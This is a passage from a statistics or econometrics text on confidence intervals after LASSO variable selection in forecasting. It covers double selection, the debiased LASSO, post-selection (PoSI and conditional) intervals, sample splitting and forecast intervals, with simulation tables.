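Omitting a control biases the survey's coefficient only if the control both predicts the outcome and is related to the survey. The first LASSO selects controls that predict the outcome, and the second selects controls related to the survey, so a control can cause this bias only if neither LASSO selects it. In that case, both relations are probably weak, and the bias depends on their product.

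Suppose there are 400 observations and 100 controls, so the theory-based penalty is about 0.21. One control has variance one and a coefficient of 0.15 in the growth equation, so the first LASSO usually misses it. The survey equals some multiple of this control plus noise of variance one. The survey's true coefficient in the growth equation is zero, and the error in that equation also has variance one.

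| Situation | Bias, in standard errors | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple of 0.8, only the first LASSO | 1.9 | 54% |
| Multiple of 0.8, both LASSOs | 0 | 95% |
| Multiple of 0.15, both miss the control | 0.4 | 93% |
| Five such controls, both miss all five | 2.0 | 47% |

With a multiple of 0.8, the second LASSO easily selects the control and the problem disappears. With a multiple of 0.15, both LASSOs tend to omit it, and coverage falls by about two percentage points. The loss becomes serious when there are several such controls and the biases from omitting them have the same sign, which the sparsity condition rules out.

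Chernozhukov, Härdle and colleagues (2020), in *LASSO-Driven Inference in Time and Space*, describe an estimator that subtracts the LASSO's fit for the other predictors from the outcome, then uses v, the residual from regressing predictor j on the other predictors, as an instrument for predictor j. They note that this estimator is exactly the debiased LASSO of Zhang and Zhang and of van de Geer and co-authors, and that double selection agrees with it to first order. The choice between them therefore matters mostly in small samples. Double selection ends in an ordinary regression, so it is easy to add controls by hand.

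### When both LASSO steps miss the same variables

Wüthrich and Zhu studied what happens when both selection steps miss several relevant controls. One of their designs has 500 observations and 200 controls, five of them relevant, and the true effect is zero. Each relevant control has the same strength in the outcome equation and in the equation for the variable of interest, where strength is the coefficient times the control's standard deviation, in units of the noise. At a strength of 0.05, double selection misses all five controls and the bias is small. At 0.15, it still misses all five with very high probability, and the bias is large. At 0.3, it finds some, and the estimate is both biased and more variable. At 0.5, it finds all five, and the estimate is centred on the true effect.

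So the bias is largest for intermediate strengths, as it was for B's coefficient in the AIC example. At a strength of 0.15, the calculation used for the table above gives a bias of 2.3 standard errors and coverage of about 38 percent for a nominal 95 percent interval.

That design used a classical penalty that requires the true noise variance. Wüthrich and Zhu also tried penalties that a researcher can compute. With the penalty that Belloni and co-authors recommend, the bias reached twice the standard deviation of the estimate with 200 observations, and was still comparable to the standard deviation with 1,000. If the estimate is normally distributed and its standard error is correct, a 95 percent interval with these biases would cover the true value about 48 and 83 percent of the time. With a penalty 50 percent higher, the bias exceeded four standard deviations at 200 observations. Halving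 the penalty and choosing it by cross-validation both gave small biases when the true effect was zero, but large biases in some designs where it was not. Wüthrich and Zhu concluded that no simple rule for the penalty works everywhere.

The bias of double selection can remain substantial even in a large sample. They proved that with 10,000 observations and 4,000 controls, a standard LASSO penalty misses every relevant control with probability at least 0.97 if each has a strength of 0.05 or less. A strength of 0.05 is five standard errors in a sample of that size, so an ordinary t-test would almost never miss such a control. With five controls at that strength in both equations, the bias is at least half a standard deviation, and with one control it is at least 0.12 standard deviations. The ratio s log p/√T is 0.41 in the five-control example, and the implied constant is about 1.25.

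They also used real data from a survey of 9,915 households to estimate the effect of eligibility for a 401(k) retirement plan on wealth. With 167 controls, double selection gave $6,624, close to the $6,752 from least squares on all controls. With no controls, the estimate was $35,670. They then drew random subsamples of 400, 800 and 1,600 households. The average estimate across subsamples could be far from the full-sample value, and the gap depended heavily on the penalty. In a second dataset, with 30,002 children and 78 controls, the bias under the 50 percent higher penalty was about one standard deviation even in subsamples of 1,600.

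Wüthrich and Zhu say that these results do not contradict the theory. They are right, because the theorems establish that the intervals are valid when s log p/√T is near zero, and 0.41 is not. But this is little comfort to a forecaster, because few forecasting samples have a value anywhere near that low. Belloni and co-authors had also advised researchers to add the controls that economic theory suggests, whatever the LASSO selects. Wüthrich and Zhu endorse this advice, which works as long as the researcher knows which controls matter. Wüthrich and Zhu also cite Angrist and Frandsen, who found double selection useful for checking how sensitive a regression is to its controls when there are many of them.

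As a practical check, Wüthrich and Zhu suggest raising both penalties by 50 percent and seeing whether the estimate moves. If it moves a lot, the interval is unreliable. A stable estimate can still be badly biased, because raising the penalties changes nothing when both LASSOs already miss all the relevant controls, as they do at a strength of 0.15 in the first design.

When there are fewer candidates than observations, their preferred alternative is least squares on all of them, with standard errors that Cattaneo and co-authors designed for regressions with many controls. (The usual heteroskedasticity-robust standard errors are inconsistent when the number of controls grows in proportion to the sample.) In the simulations, this method had nearly exact coverage at every strength, and its intervals were only somewhat wider. It does not require sparsity, but it quickly becomes less precise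 as p approaches T. Its standard error is about √(T/(T − p)) times what it would be if the right controls were known. This factor is 1.15 for 100 predictors and 400 observations, and 2.4 for 100 predictors and 120 observations. Least squares is therefore usually too imprecise to replace the LASSO in a short rolling window.

### Serially correlated data

The original theorems for both methods assume independent observations. With time series, the first part of the estimation error is an average of v(t)u(t+1) over time, so its standard error has to use the long-run variance of that product. The theory also needs new bounds on how often a useless predictor looks useful by chance.

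Adamek and colleagues supply both for the debiased LASSO. They assume that the series are stationary, depend mostly on recent shocks (near-epoch dependence), and have slightly more than four finite moments. The number of predictors may exceed the number of observations. The smallest eigenvalue of the predictors' covariance matrix must stay away from zero, which rules out exact duplicates and makes near-duplicates difficult to handle. The model need not be correctly specified. If it omits a lag, the target is the best linear projection on the listed candidates, and the errors may be serially correlated. Allowing for serial correlation is necessary because the regressions that produce v relate variables dated in the same month and ignore their dynamics, so v is autocorrelated in most time-series applications.

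Their standard error uses the Newey–West estimator of the long-run variance, which adds up sample autocovariances with weights that decline linearly to zero at a cutoff set by an automatic rule from Andrews (1991). For a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.5 and 120 observations, the rule gives a cutoff of seven, so the lag-one autocovariance gets weight 6/7 and the lag-six one 1/7. Even with exact autocovariances, the estimate would be 2.4 times the ordinary variance instead of the correct 3 times. The standard error would then be about 10 percent too small and coverage about 92 percent.

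They also adapt the theory-based penalty to serial correlation. They simulate normal vectors with the estimated long-run covariance matrix of the products of predictors and errors, and set λ from a high quantile of the largest element. Because the residuals depend on λ, they repeat these steps until λ converges.

In their main simulation, the outcome depends on its own lag, with a coefficient of 0.6, and on five or ten of up to 1,000 other predictors. The predictors come in blocks of five that influence each other over time. Sample sizes run from 100 to 1,000, with 2,000 simulated datasets for each. In a second simulation, all the predictors depend on one common factor, the relevant ones most strongly, which should make omitted-variable bias easy to incur.

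| Coefficient and design | Lowest coverage | Highest coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome's own lag, independent errors | 93.6% | 96.5% |
| First predictor, independent errors | 72.0% | 85.0% |
| First predictor, errors with changing volatility | 72.1% | 83.9% |
| First predictor, correlated shocks to the predictors | 88.7% | 95.0% |
| First predictor, factor design | 84.9% | 95.6% |

The nominal level is 95 percent throughout. The method works at every sample size for the outcome's own lag, but coverage is often poor for the first predictor, which has a large coefficient, and does not improve steadily with more data. With 101 regressors and independent errors, its coverage is 81 percent at 100 observations, 73 percent at 200, 75 percent at 500 and 84 percent at 1,000. If the standard errors are right, coverage of 72 percent means a bias of about 1.4 standard errors.

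Adamek and colleagues traced part of the problem to the penalty. They mapped coverage over a grid of penalties for the two kinds of regression and found good coverage somewhere on the grid in nearly every design, so a better choice of penalties could in principle fix the problem. Coverage was low where both penalties were large, and their rule tended to choose penalties near that region. Using BIC instead made coverage somewhat worse overall, and the region of good coverage differed between the two coefficients. These results resemble what Wüthrich and Zhu found for independent data, which suggests that the difficulty lies more in the LASSO steps than in the serial correlation.

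### Testing several coefficients together

For 100 intervals to all contain their true values with 95 percent probability, a forecaster has to raise the multiplier from 1.96 to about 3.5 if the estimates are independent, and by less if they are correlated.

Chernozhukov and colleagues find the right multiplier with a block bootstrap. They cut the sample into blocks of consecutive periods and compute how much each period contributes to the error of the debiased estimate. They multiply all the contributions in a block by one random normal number drawn for that block, add them up, and repeat this many times, recording the largest standardised total across the coefficients. The 95 percent quantile of that maximum is the multiplier. Keeping neighbouring periods together preserves the serial correlation. The procedure also avoids the failure of the ordinary bootstrap for the LASSO, because it never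 re-estimates the LASSO and imitates only the part of the error that is an average. Their theory covers systems of many regressions at once, but it requires more than eight finite moments, a demanding condition for daily financial returns. For heavy-tailed errors they offer a version that replaces least squares with least absolute deviations in the last step.

Granger causality tests are a common use of joint inference in forecasting. One series Granger-causes another if its past improves the forecast of the other, given the past of everything else in the model. Hecq, Margaritella and Smeekes (2023) used double selection to build such a test for large systems. The forecaster runs one LASSO for the outcome and one for each lag being tested, then tests those lags jointly in a least-squares regression that includes them and all the selected variables.

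Adamek and colleagues ran the equivalent test with the debiased LASSO, in systems of 51 to 501 series with two lags each. When there was no causality, a test at the 5 percent level rejected in 5.0 to 10.6 percent of samples, and more data did not lower the rate. When the true coefficient was −0.16, the test detected it in about 40 percent of samples with 100 observations, 75 to 78 percent with 200, and at least 98 percent with 500. So with ten years of monthly data, a failure to reject is weak evidence that a series does not help.

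### Using the autocorrelation to get shorter intervals

Using the long-run variance corrects the interval for serial correlation but does not make the estimate more precise. Chronopoulos, Chrysikou and Kapetanios (2025), in *High Dimensional Generalised Penalised Least Squares*, remove the autocorrelation first. They run a preliminary LASSO, fit an autoregression to its residuals, and use the fitted coefficients to transform the outcome and predictors. If the residuals follow a first-order autoregression with a coefficient of 0.9, for example, they subtract 0.9 times the previous month's value from each monthly value. They then apply the debiased LASSO to the transformed data.

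In their simulations, the new method and the ordinary debiased LASSO both had high average coverage, with the debiased LASSO's slightly higher in some cases. With 200 observations, 100 predictors and errors with an autocorrelation of 0.9, the new method was more precise. Its average standard error was 0.06, against 0.15 for the debiased LASSO, and its power to detect a non-zero coefficient was 87 percent, against 66 percent. With independent errors, the two were equally precise.

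The method assumes strict exogeneity, which is a problem for forecasting. The errors must be unrelated to the predictors at all dates, past and future. A lagged outcome violates this assumption because this month's error is part of this month's outcome, which is a predictor next month. An interest rate that the central bank raises after an inflation surprise also violates it. The method therefore suits regressions on outside variables such as the weather much better than it suits the usual macroeconomic forecasting model.

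### Predictors that wander

Stationarity is a strong assumption for many forecasting variables. Dividend yields, interest rates and unemployment can stay above or below their averages for years, and some series behave like random walks. *On LASSO for Predictive Regression* (2018) explains that ordinary tests are severely distorted when the predictor is very persistent and its shocks are correlated with the errors in the outcome.

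Suppose a forecaster regresses next month's stock return on this month's dividend yield alone. A jump in prices raises the return and lowers the yield, so shocks to the two are strongly negatively correlated, say at −0.9. If the yield has a monthly autoregressive coefficient of 0.97, the bias in the regression's slope is about 1.3 standard errors with 120 months of data, by a standard approximation. This bias arises without any variable selection, and it would not be removed by the debiased LASSO, which corrects only for shrinkage.

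Persistence also disturbs the LASSO itself. The sample standard deviation of a random walk grows roughly with √T, while that of a stationary series settles down, so one penalty treats the two very differently. *On LASSO for Predictive Regression* accordingly compares the plain LASSO, a version that scales each penalty by the predictor's standard deviation, and the adaptive LASSO, for mixtures of stationary, random-walk and cointegrated predictors. (Cointegrated series wander individually, but some combination of them does not.)

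*LASSO Inference for High Dimensional Predictive Regressions* (2024) replaces v with the residuals from a LASSO regression of an instrument on the other predictors. The instrument is a filtered, less persistent version of the predictor, so the residuals return to their mean fast enough for the normal approximation to hold. Such an instrument generally widens the interval because it is imperfectly correlated with the predictor.

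### Coefficients that change over time

All the methods so far assume that the full-model coefficient is fixed, but forecasters who use rolling windows usually suspect that it changes over time. If a coefficient rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.5 over a 120-month window, a regression on that window estimates roughly its average, 0.35. An interval around this estimate may be valid for the average and still miss 0.5, the value that matters for the next forecast.

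*Local Inference for High-dimensional Time Series* (Bodelet, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026) develops a debiased LASSO for the coefficient at a given date. It gives the most weight to observations near that date, both in the LASSO for the outcome and in the regression that produces v. The penalty may differ from date to date. The weighting reduces the effective number of observations, so a dataset with far more months than predictors can still have fewer effective observations than predictors at any one date.

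Their sparsity condition is local too. It counts the predictors whose coefficients are non-zero at some point within a neighbourhood of the date, so different predictors may matter in different decades. Sparsity also limits the error from approximating a slowly changing series by a stationary one near each date, as the usual theory does, because that error grows with the number of drifting coefficients. With 100 coefficients drifting at similar speeds, the error is about ten times as large as with one. If only four of them are active near the date, it is about twice as large as with one.

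Debiasing removes the LASSO's shrinkage bias but leaves the bias from averaging a coefficient that changes over time. Bodelet and colleagues therefore need the weights to concentrate on a short enough period to satisfy two conditions, one for the drift in the coefficients and one for the drift in the series themselves. Shortening the window to follow a changing economy makes the debiased LASSO's sparsity condition harder to meet, because the effective sample size replaces T. With 100 candidates and five active predictors, s log p/√T is 0.86 for 720 months of data but 2.1 if the weighting leaves an effective sample of 120 months.

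## Intervals for the coefficients of the model that was selected

The debiased LASSO and double selection both target the full-model coefficient, and both need more sparsity than is usual in short forecasting samples. Other statisticians abandon that target. They think the regression on all the candidates is no truer than a regression on fewer of them, and that a forecaster who selects five predictors should report intervals for the regression on those five.

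### The case for a target that depends on the selection

*Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of predicting who will buy a high-tech gadget. A regression on age alone might show that younger people are less likely to buy. A regression on age and income might show that they are more likely to buy than older people with the same income. The age slopes have opposite signs because young people earn less, and both are correct answers to different questions. If income data are hard to get or barely improve the fit, nothing is wrong with the regression on age alone.

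On this view, a dropped predictor has no coefficient in the selected model, just as a survey that was never collected has none. Dropping it is therefore not a claim that its coefficient is zero. The full model matters only as the list of candidate predictors.

The target of these intervals depends on the data, but Lee, Sun and colleagues (2016) point out in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* that the possible targets are fixed numbers. With p candidate predictors there are p × 2^(p−1) of them, one for each predictor in each model that contains it, so ten candidates give 5,120. The data determine only which of these numbers the forecaster tries to estimate.

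Coverage must then be defined differently, because survey A has no coefficient in the selected model when the LASSO drops it. Berk and colleagues require that, in at least 95 percent of samples, all the intervals for the selected model contain their targets. Lee and colleagues require 95 percent coverage for each coefficient among the samples in which the LASSO selects the same model. Their requirement implies that, on average, at most 5 percent of the reported intervals miss their targets.

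### Intervals wide enough for any selection

Berk and colleagues keep the usual form of the interval, the estimate plus or minus K standard errors, but use a K larger than 1.96. For every coefficient in every possible submodel, they consider how many standard errors the estimate lies from its target in that submodel. K is the 95th percentile of the largest of these distances. Because the largest distance is taken over all submodels, K is large enough whichever one the forecaster picks.

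This argument holds however the forecaster chose the model. The method, which Berk and colleagues call PoSI (post-selection inference), remains valid after a LASSO with a cross-validated λ, after three LASSOs with different λ's, or after someone looked at a plot and removed a variable by hand.

K depends on the correlations between the predictors. It is smallest when they are uncorrelated, and it never exceeds the constant from Scheffé's method, an older technique that covers every linear combination of the coefficients at once. With a known noise variance, the limits at 95 percent are:

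| Candidates | Smallest possible K | Scheffé's constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.24 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 2.80 | 4.28 |
| 20 | 3.02 | 5.60 |
| 100 | 3.47 | 11.15 |

K grows with the number of candidates p, like √(log p) for the most favourable correlations and like √p for the least favourable. *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection* (2013) gives an upper limit of about 0.866√p for large p, or 8.7 for 100 candidates. An interval with that K is more than four times as long as the naive one.

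A forecaster can lower K by ruling out some models in advance. If the maximum size of the model is fixed, K grows only like √(log p). With 100 candidates and at most five in the model, there are still 393 million coefficients to cover, but a crude bound that adds up their error probabilities gives a K of 6.4. The forecaster can also discard near-duplicate predictors before looking at the outcome, because a choice that ignores the outcome does not distort inference. K is hard to compute exactly. Berk and colleagues report that simulation is accurate enough for up to about 20 candidates, and they use upper bounds beyond that.

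K is usually larger than the LASSO requires, because it also protects against much worse ways of choosing a model. A researcher who searches all the models and reports the one with the most significant coefficient needs the full K. *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* (2020) instead derives a constant for a given selection procedure, which depends on how stable that procedure is.

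The assumptions are restrictive for forecasting. Berk and colleagues treat the predictors as fixed numbers, which a lagged outcome is not, and assume independent normal errors with constant variance. They also need an estimate of that variance that is independent of all the coefficient estimates. Bachoc, Preinerstorfer and Steinberger (2016), in *Uniformly valid confidence intervals post-model-selection*, dropped normality and constant variance, and showed that a variance estimate that tends to be too high is good enough. They still assumed independent observations and described dependent data as an open question.

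### Intervals that allow for the LASSO's own rule

Lee and colleagues use the fact that, for a fixed λ, the LASSO selects a particular set of predictors with particular signs exactly when the data satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Each selected predictor adds one inequality, which requires its coefficient to keep its sign after shrinkage. Each dropped predictor adds two, which keep its covariance with the LASSO residual between −λ and λ. Selecting five predictors from 100 therefore gives 195 inequalities. The outcome series that satisfy all of them form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides.

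To get an interval for one coefficient in the selected model, Lee and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Split the data into the least-squares estimate of that coefficient and a remainder that is independent of it.
2. Hold the remainder fixed. Each inequality then becomes an upper or a lower limit on the estimate, and the tightest limits give a range.
3. Given the selection, the estimate follows a normal distribution truncated to that range. The interval contains every value of the coefficient for which the observed estimate would not fall in the outer 2.5 percent of either tail.

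With uncorrelated predictors, the range is easy to find. In the earlier example with 400 observations, a standard error of 0.05 and λ = 0.07, the LASSO selects a predictor with a positive sign if its least-squares estimate is above 0.07. Given that selection, the estimate follows a normal distribution truncated below at 0.07. The table compares the resulting 95 percent intervals with the naive interval and the simultaneous interval for 100 uncorrelated candidates.

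| Least-squares estimate | Naive | Simultaneous | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.075 | −0.02 to 0.17 | −0.10 to 0.25 | −1.77 to 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.20 | −0.07 to 0.27 | −0.21 to 0.19 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.25 | −0.02 to 0.32 | 0.01 to 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.08 to 0.42 | 0.15 to 0.35 |

When the estimate is far above the cutoff of 0.07, the conditional interval is almost identical to the naive one, because the LASSO was very unlikely to drop a predictor with an estimate of, say, 0.25. When the estimate is just above the cutoff, the conditional interval is extremely long. With an estimate of 0.075, for example, it cannot rule out a true coefficient of −1. Such a coefficient would almost never produce an estimate above 0.07, but if it did, the estimate would almost certainly be just above 0.07, as 0.075 is. The method considers only samples in which the LASSO selected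 the predictor with a positive sign, so it does not take into account how improbable such a sample would be if the coefficient were −1.

When the estimate is d standard errors above the cutoff and d is small, the interval is about 3.7/d standard errors long. Estimates very near the cutoff are common enough that the average length is infinite. McCloskey (2020), in *Hybrid Confidence Intervals for Informative Uniform Asymptotic Inference After Model Selection*, credits Kivaranovic and Leeb with the general result that conditional intervals can have infinite expected length.

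Much of the interval's length comes from conditioning on the sign as well as on the selected set, which *More powerful post-selection inference, with application to the Lasso* (2018) criticises. If we condition only on the selection of the predictor, the estimate could also have been below −0.07, and the interval for an estimate of 0.075 shrinks to between −0.05 and 0.13. With correlated predictors, leaving out the sign requires a separate range for every combination of signs, and 15 selected predictors have 32,768 combinations. Lee and colleagues therefore offer the signed version as an alternative that needs less computation. In their simulation with 25 observations and 50 predictors, the two versions gave almost identical intervals when the signal was strong, but the signed version gave some very wide intervals when it was weak.

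They also applied the method to a dataset on the progression of diabetes, where the LASSO selected four variables. For the strong effects, the conditional intervals nearly matched the naive ones, while the simultaneous intervals were 1.36 times as long as the naive ones. The variable S3 was significant by its naive interval but not by any of the corrected ones.

The theory requires normal errors and a λ that does not depend on the outcome, which rules out choosing λ by cross-validation. Like the PoSI theory, it treats the predictors as fixed. The truncation argument works for any known error covariance matrix, so it could in principle handle serial correlation, but a forecaster would have to know that matrix.

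### Hybrid and randomised intervals

McCloskey combines the two methods to limit the interval's length. The forecaster first computes a simultaneous interval at a higher level than needed, say 99.5 percent, and then constructs a conditional interval as if the target were known to lie inside it. This removes implausible values such as −1.77. The assumption is false in at most 0.5 percent of samples, so the forecaster compensates by running the conditional step at 95/99.5 = 95.5 percent instead of 95. Overall coverage is at least 0.995 × 0.955 = 0.95.

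For the estimate of 0.075 above, the hybrid interval runs from −0.13 to 0.13. For an estimate of 0.25, it is practically the same as the naive interval. A hybrid interval is never longer than the simultaneous interval that the forecaster started from. In some designs of McCloskey's LASSO simulations, the 95th percentile of interval length was more than 34 times larger for conditional intervals than for hybrid ones.

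The guarantee is weaker, because hybrid intervals have 95 percent coverage on average over the models that the LASSO might select, but not necessarily for each model separately. This seems worth accepting for most forecasters, who have no special interest in the samples that lead to one set of predictors. Hybrid intervals also require a known selection rule, so they are no longer valid if the forecaster removes a variable by hand.

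Adding random noise to the selection step also shortens conditional intervals. The noise makes the cutoff gradual, and *An Exact Sampler for Inference after Polyhedral Model Selection* (2023) describes the resulting distribution as a soft-truncated normal. An estimate just above 0.07 no longer implies that a slightly smaller one would have excluded the predictor, because the noise might have led the LASSO to select it anyway. The drawback is that the selected set depends partly on a random number generator.

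### Selecting on one part of the data and inferring on the other

Sample splitting gives valid intervals under standard theory when observations are independent. The forecaster runs the LASSO on half the data, fits least squares to the selected predictors on the other half, and reports the usual least-squares interval. This works with any selection rule, including a cross-validated λ, because the second half was not used to choose the predictors. The intervals are about √2 times as long as naive intervals from the full sample.

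Cutting the sample from 120 months to 60 also makes selection worse. With 100 candidate predictors and a noise variance of one, it raises the theory-based λ from 0.37 to 0.53. The LASSO therefore misses more of the weak predictors, and the intervals are for the coefficients of a model that the forecaster might not have chosen with all 120 months.

With time series, the halves should be consecutive blocks. If the forecaster assigned months to the halves at random, most months in one half would have a neighbour in the other, and the halves would share much of the same noise. Consecutive blocks are related mainly through the months near the boundary. How much this matters depends on how fast the dependence fades. For a first-order autoregression over 120 months, the correlation between the average of the first 60 months and the average of the last 60 is:

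| Autoregressive coefficient | Correlation between the halves |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.97 | 0.36 |

Splitting works nearly as well as it does with independent data if the products of predictors and errors have short memory. A forecaster can make the halves even less dependent by leaving out some months between them. With a coefficient of 0.97, a gap of a year would not help much, since 0.97¹² is 0.69.

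The standard error in the second half must use the long-run variance, and 60 months is a short sample for estimating it. The relation between the predictors and the outcome may also have changed between the halves. In that case the interval is for the second-half coefficient in a model selected on the first half. That coefficient is still well defined, and it is probably more useful for forecasting if the second half is the recent one.

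### One simulation with both targets

Leeb and colleagues compared the two targets in a simulation with 30 observations, 10 predictors and a nominal level of 95 percent. The three designs were the watershed data mentioned earlier, a set of correlations chosen to make the simultaneous constant small, and another chosen to make it large. They forced the first predictor into every model and let AIC, BIC or the LASSO choose among the other nine. For each combination, they searched 10,000 random coefficient vectors for the worst coverage of the first predictor's interval, then estimated the coverage at that vector from 500,000 new samples. The table gives the range of this worst-case coverage over the three designs.

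| Target | Selection by | Naive | Simultaneous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selected-model coefficient | AIC | 81–92% | 99–100% |
| Selected-model coefficient | BIC | 84–89% | 99–100% |
| Selected-model coefficient | LASSO | 93–95% | 100% |
| Full-model coefficient | AIC | 54–82% | 83–91% |
| Full-model coefficient | BIC | 26–51% | 48–65% |
| Full-model coefficient | LASSO | 1–10% | 5–12% |

After the LASSO, the naive interval for the selected-model coefficient is nearly right, and the simultaneous interval is wider than necessary. Neither interval is useful for the full-model coefficient, because both are centred in the wrong place and widening them does not correct that. The simultaneous intervals were not designed for the full-model coefficient.

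The LASSO rows are so extreme because the LASSO usually dropped all nine optional predictors in this simulation. The naive interval works for the selected-model coefficient because the selected model hardly depends on the data. But the first predictor then absorbs the effects of the dropped ones, so coverage of its full-model coefficient is very poor. The randomly drawn coefficients gave fairly weak signals, with the predictors explaining about a quarter of the variation in the outcome on average, so the results might differ with stronger signals or a smaller λ.

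Forcing the first predictor into the model matters even more. Because this predictor never had to pass a threshold, its estimate is not exaggerated in the way that estimates for LASSO-selected predictors are. When predictors are uncorrelated, the selected-model coefficient equals the full-model coefficient, so the earlier calculation for λ = 0.13 applies to both. In that calculation, the naive interval missed the true value of zero for every useless predictor that the LASSO selected. The 93 to 95 percent coverage therefore holds for a predictor that the forecaster had already decided to keep, but does not extend to predictors that the LASSO selected.

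### How long the intervals are in practice

Bachoc and colleagues compared simultaneous and conditional intervals for predictors found by a search. They used least angle regression, a procedure closely related to the LASSO that adds one predictor at a time, on 50 observations and 10 predictors. Only two predictors mattered. After each of the first three steps, they computed an interval for the predictor added last, at a nominal level of 90 percent. With independent predictors and normal errors, the lengths were:

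| Step | Simultaneous, median | Simultaneous, 90th percentile | Conditional, median | Conditional, 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 21.3 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 11.1 | 62.1 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 24.5 | infinite |

The simultaneous intervals covered their targets 98 to 100 percent of the time, and the conditional ones 87 to 89 percent. With correlated predictors, the median length of the conditional interval at the third step was 98, against 11 for the simultaneous interval. The infinite value comes from the software, which sometimes returns an unbounded interval although the theoretical length is finite. These results are consistent with Lee and colleagues' diabetes example, where the conditional intervals were the shortest of the corrected ones. The strong diabetes variables were far from the cutoff, while the third predictor here was usually noise that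 had only just passed it.

Bachoc and colleagues also considered a researcher who searches the best-fitting models for the largest t-statistic, with 100 observations and five predictors. Coverage of the simultaneous intervals was then 88 to 94 percent, close to the nominal 90. The intervals have extra width in the LASSO-like case because they also protect against this kind of search.

In *Statistical Inference After Variable Selection in Cox Models*, Schemet and Friedrich-Welz (2026) compared sample splitting, conditional intervals and the debiased LASSO on survival data. The Cox model relates predictors to the rate at which an event such as death occurs. They simulated 1,000 datasets for each setting, with 75 to 800 patients and 10 to 50 predictors, and computed intervals at a nominal level of 90 percent.

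Splitting and the debiased LASSO had coverage close to nominal with about 300 patients or more. Conditional intervals were the longest and covered the true coefficient too rarely, especially with a cross-validated λ. Schemet and Friedrich-Welz attribute this to the violated assumption of a fixed λ, which most forecasters who use the LASSO also violate. The debiased LASSO gave the shortest intervals. When the true coefficient was zero, it rejected the null hypothesis at about the nominal rate, while splitting rejected it too often.

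The ranking compares methods that estimate different things, because the debiased LASSO targets the full-model coefficient and the other two target the selected-model coefficient. The patients were also independent of each other and the relevant predictors fairly strong, so the debiased LASSO's good results here do not offset its poor coverage in the time-series simulations of Adamek and colleagues. The evidence against conditional intervals with a cross-validated λ applies more readily to forecasting, because those intervals assume a fixed λ and cross-validation violates that assumption in time series too.

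### Who needs a coefficient that changes with the selection?

Leeb and colleagues write that at least one of them finds the merits of the selected-model target debatable. Their first reason is that its meaning depends on the data and on the selection rule. If one analyst selects variables with AIC and another uses the LASSO on the same sample, they may report intervals for different quantities under the same variable name.

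Their second reason concerns the noise variance. Berk and colleagues defend the selected-model target on the grounds that no correct full model is available, but their intervals need an independent estimate of the noise variance. This usually comes from fitting a full model, with fewer predictors than observations, and assuming that it is correct. Under that assumption the true coefficients are well defined and, Leeb and colleagues argue, would typically be what people want to know. Bachoc and colleagues largely answer this technical point, because their variance estimates may come from a wrong model as long as any error is upward, but the complaint about meaning remains.

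Lee and colleagues object that inference about the true coefficients requires a correct linear model and sparsity. Adamek and colleagues' theory no longer requires a correct model, but it still requires sparsity. Selected-model intervals do not require sparsity, which is their main advantage in a short window. A forecaster can ask for the best forecast from five selected predictors without assuming that the other 95 are irrelevant.

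Berk and colleagues choose the target according to the purpose of the equation. They reserve the full-model view for equations that describe how the outcome comes about, and use the selected-model view for equations that only describe association. They consider the selected-model view especially apt for deciding which predictors to measure in future. A statistical office fits this description well if it uses a LASSO once to pick five surveys, cancels the others and then publishes an indicator from those five for ten years. The indicator's users will rely on the slopes of that equation, so intervals for those slopes are worth having.

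An economist who wants to know whether survey A contains information that survey B lacks can't learn this from A's coefficient in the selected model unless the model also includes B. When a forecaster reruns the LASSO in every rolling window, the target for A's coefficient jumps whenever B drops out, and the intervals before and after the jump may both contain their targets. Berk and colleagues say explicitly that their guarantee concerns the procedure over repeated samples and gives no basis for comparing two particular selections. Readers who saw a series of such intervals plotted over time would probably take it as evidence of a changing economy, even if a footnote warned against it.

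## Intervals around forecasts from a selected model

Next month's inflation is the same quantity whichever predictors the LASSO keeps, whereas survey A's coefficient changes meaning when survey B drops out of the model. The forecaster will also observe next month's inflation, so they can check forecast intervals against what happened, which is impossible for intervals around coefficients.

### Three parts of a forecast error

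The error of a forecast from a selected model has three parts:

forecast error = future noise + wrong-model error + coefficient error.

Future noise is u(T+1), which no linear combination of the candidates predicts. Wrong-model error is the gap between the best forecast from all the candidates and the best forecast from the selected predictors. Coefficient error is the gap between the best forecast from the selected predictors and the forecast made with estimated coefficients. In the two-survey example, B's coefficient is 0.5 and its correlation with A is 0.8, so a model that contains only A has a wrong-model error with variance 0.5² × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.09, compared with a noise variance of, say, one.

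The textbook interval for the future value is

forecast ± 1.96 × s × √(1 + h),

where s² is the residual variance and h allows for coefficient error. With k predictors, h averages about k/T. If the forecaster had fixed the model in advance, this interval would allow for all three parts. In the regression on A alone, s² estimates 1.09, which is noise and wrong-model error together. Coverage would be 95 percent on average, though not in every month. If B is two standard deviations above the level that A implies, the forecast is 0.6 too low and coverage is about 92 percent.

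Selection makes both s and h too small. The LASSO picks predictors that happen to fit this sample, so the residuals are smaller than future forecast errors. The selected predictors' coefficients are also exaggerated, which adds more out-of-sample error than k/T allows for.

### How far a search lowers the residual variance

Suppose there are T = 100 observations and 100 predictors that are all pure noise. Each predictor has a t-ratio beyond ±2.7 in about 0.7 percent of samples, so the chance that at least one of the 100 does is about 1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰, or one half. The largest t-ratio is therefore typically near 2.7 in absolute value, and that predictor appears to explain t²/(t² + T − 2) = 7.3/105.3, or about 7 percent, of the variance.

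One such predictor does little harm to the interval, but several do much more. If the predictors are uncorrelated in the sample, the best seven together appear to explain about 35 percent of the variance. The usual correction, dividing the sum of squared residuals by 93 instead of 100, still leaves s² about 30 percent too low. The interval then extends 1.96 × √0.7 = 1.64 true standard deviations each way, so its coverage is 90 percent instead of 95. Coefficient error lowers coverage further, to about 84 percent, because the true coefficients are all zero and using the seven estimates adds about 0.35 times the noise variance to the variance of the forecast error.

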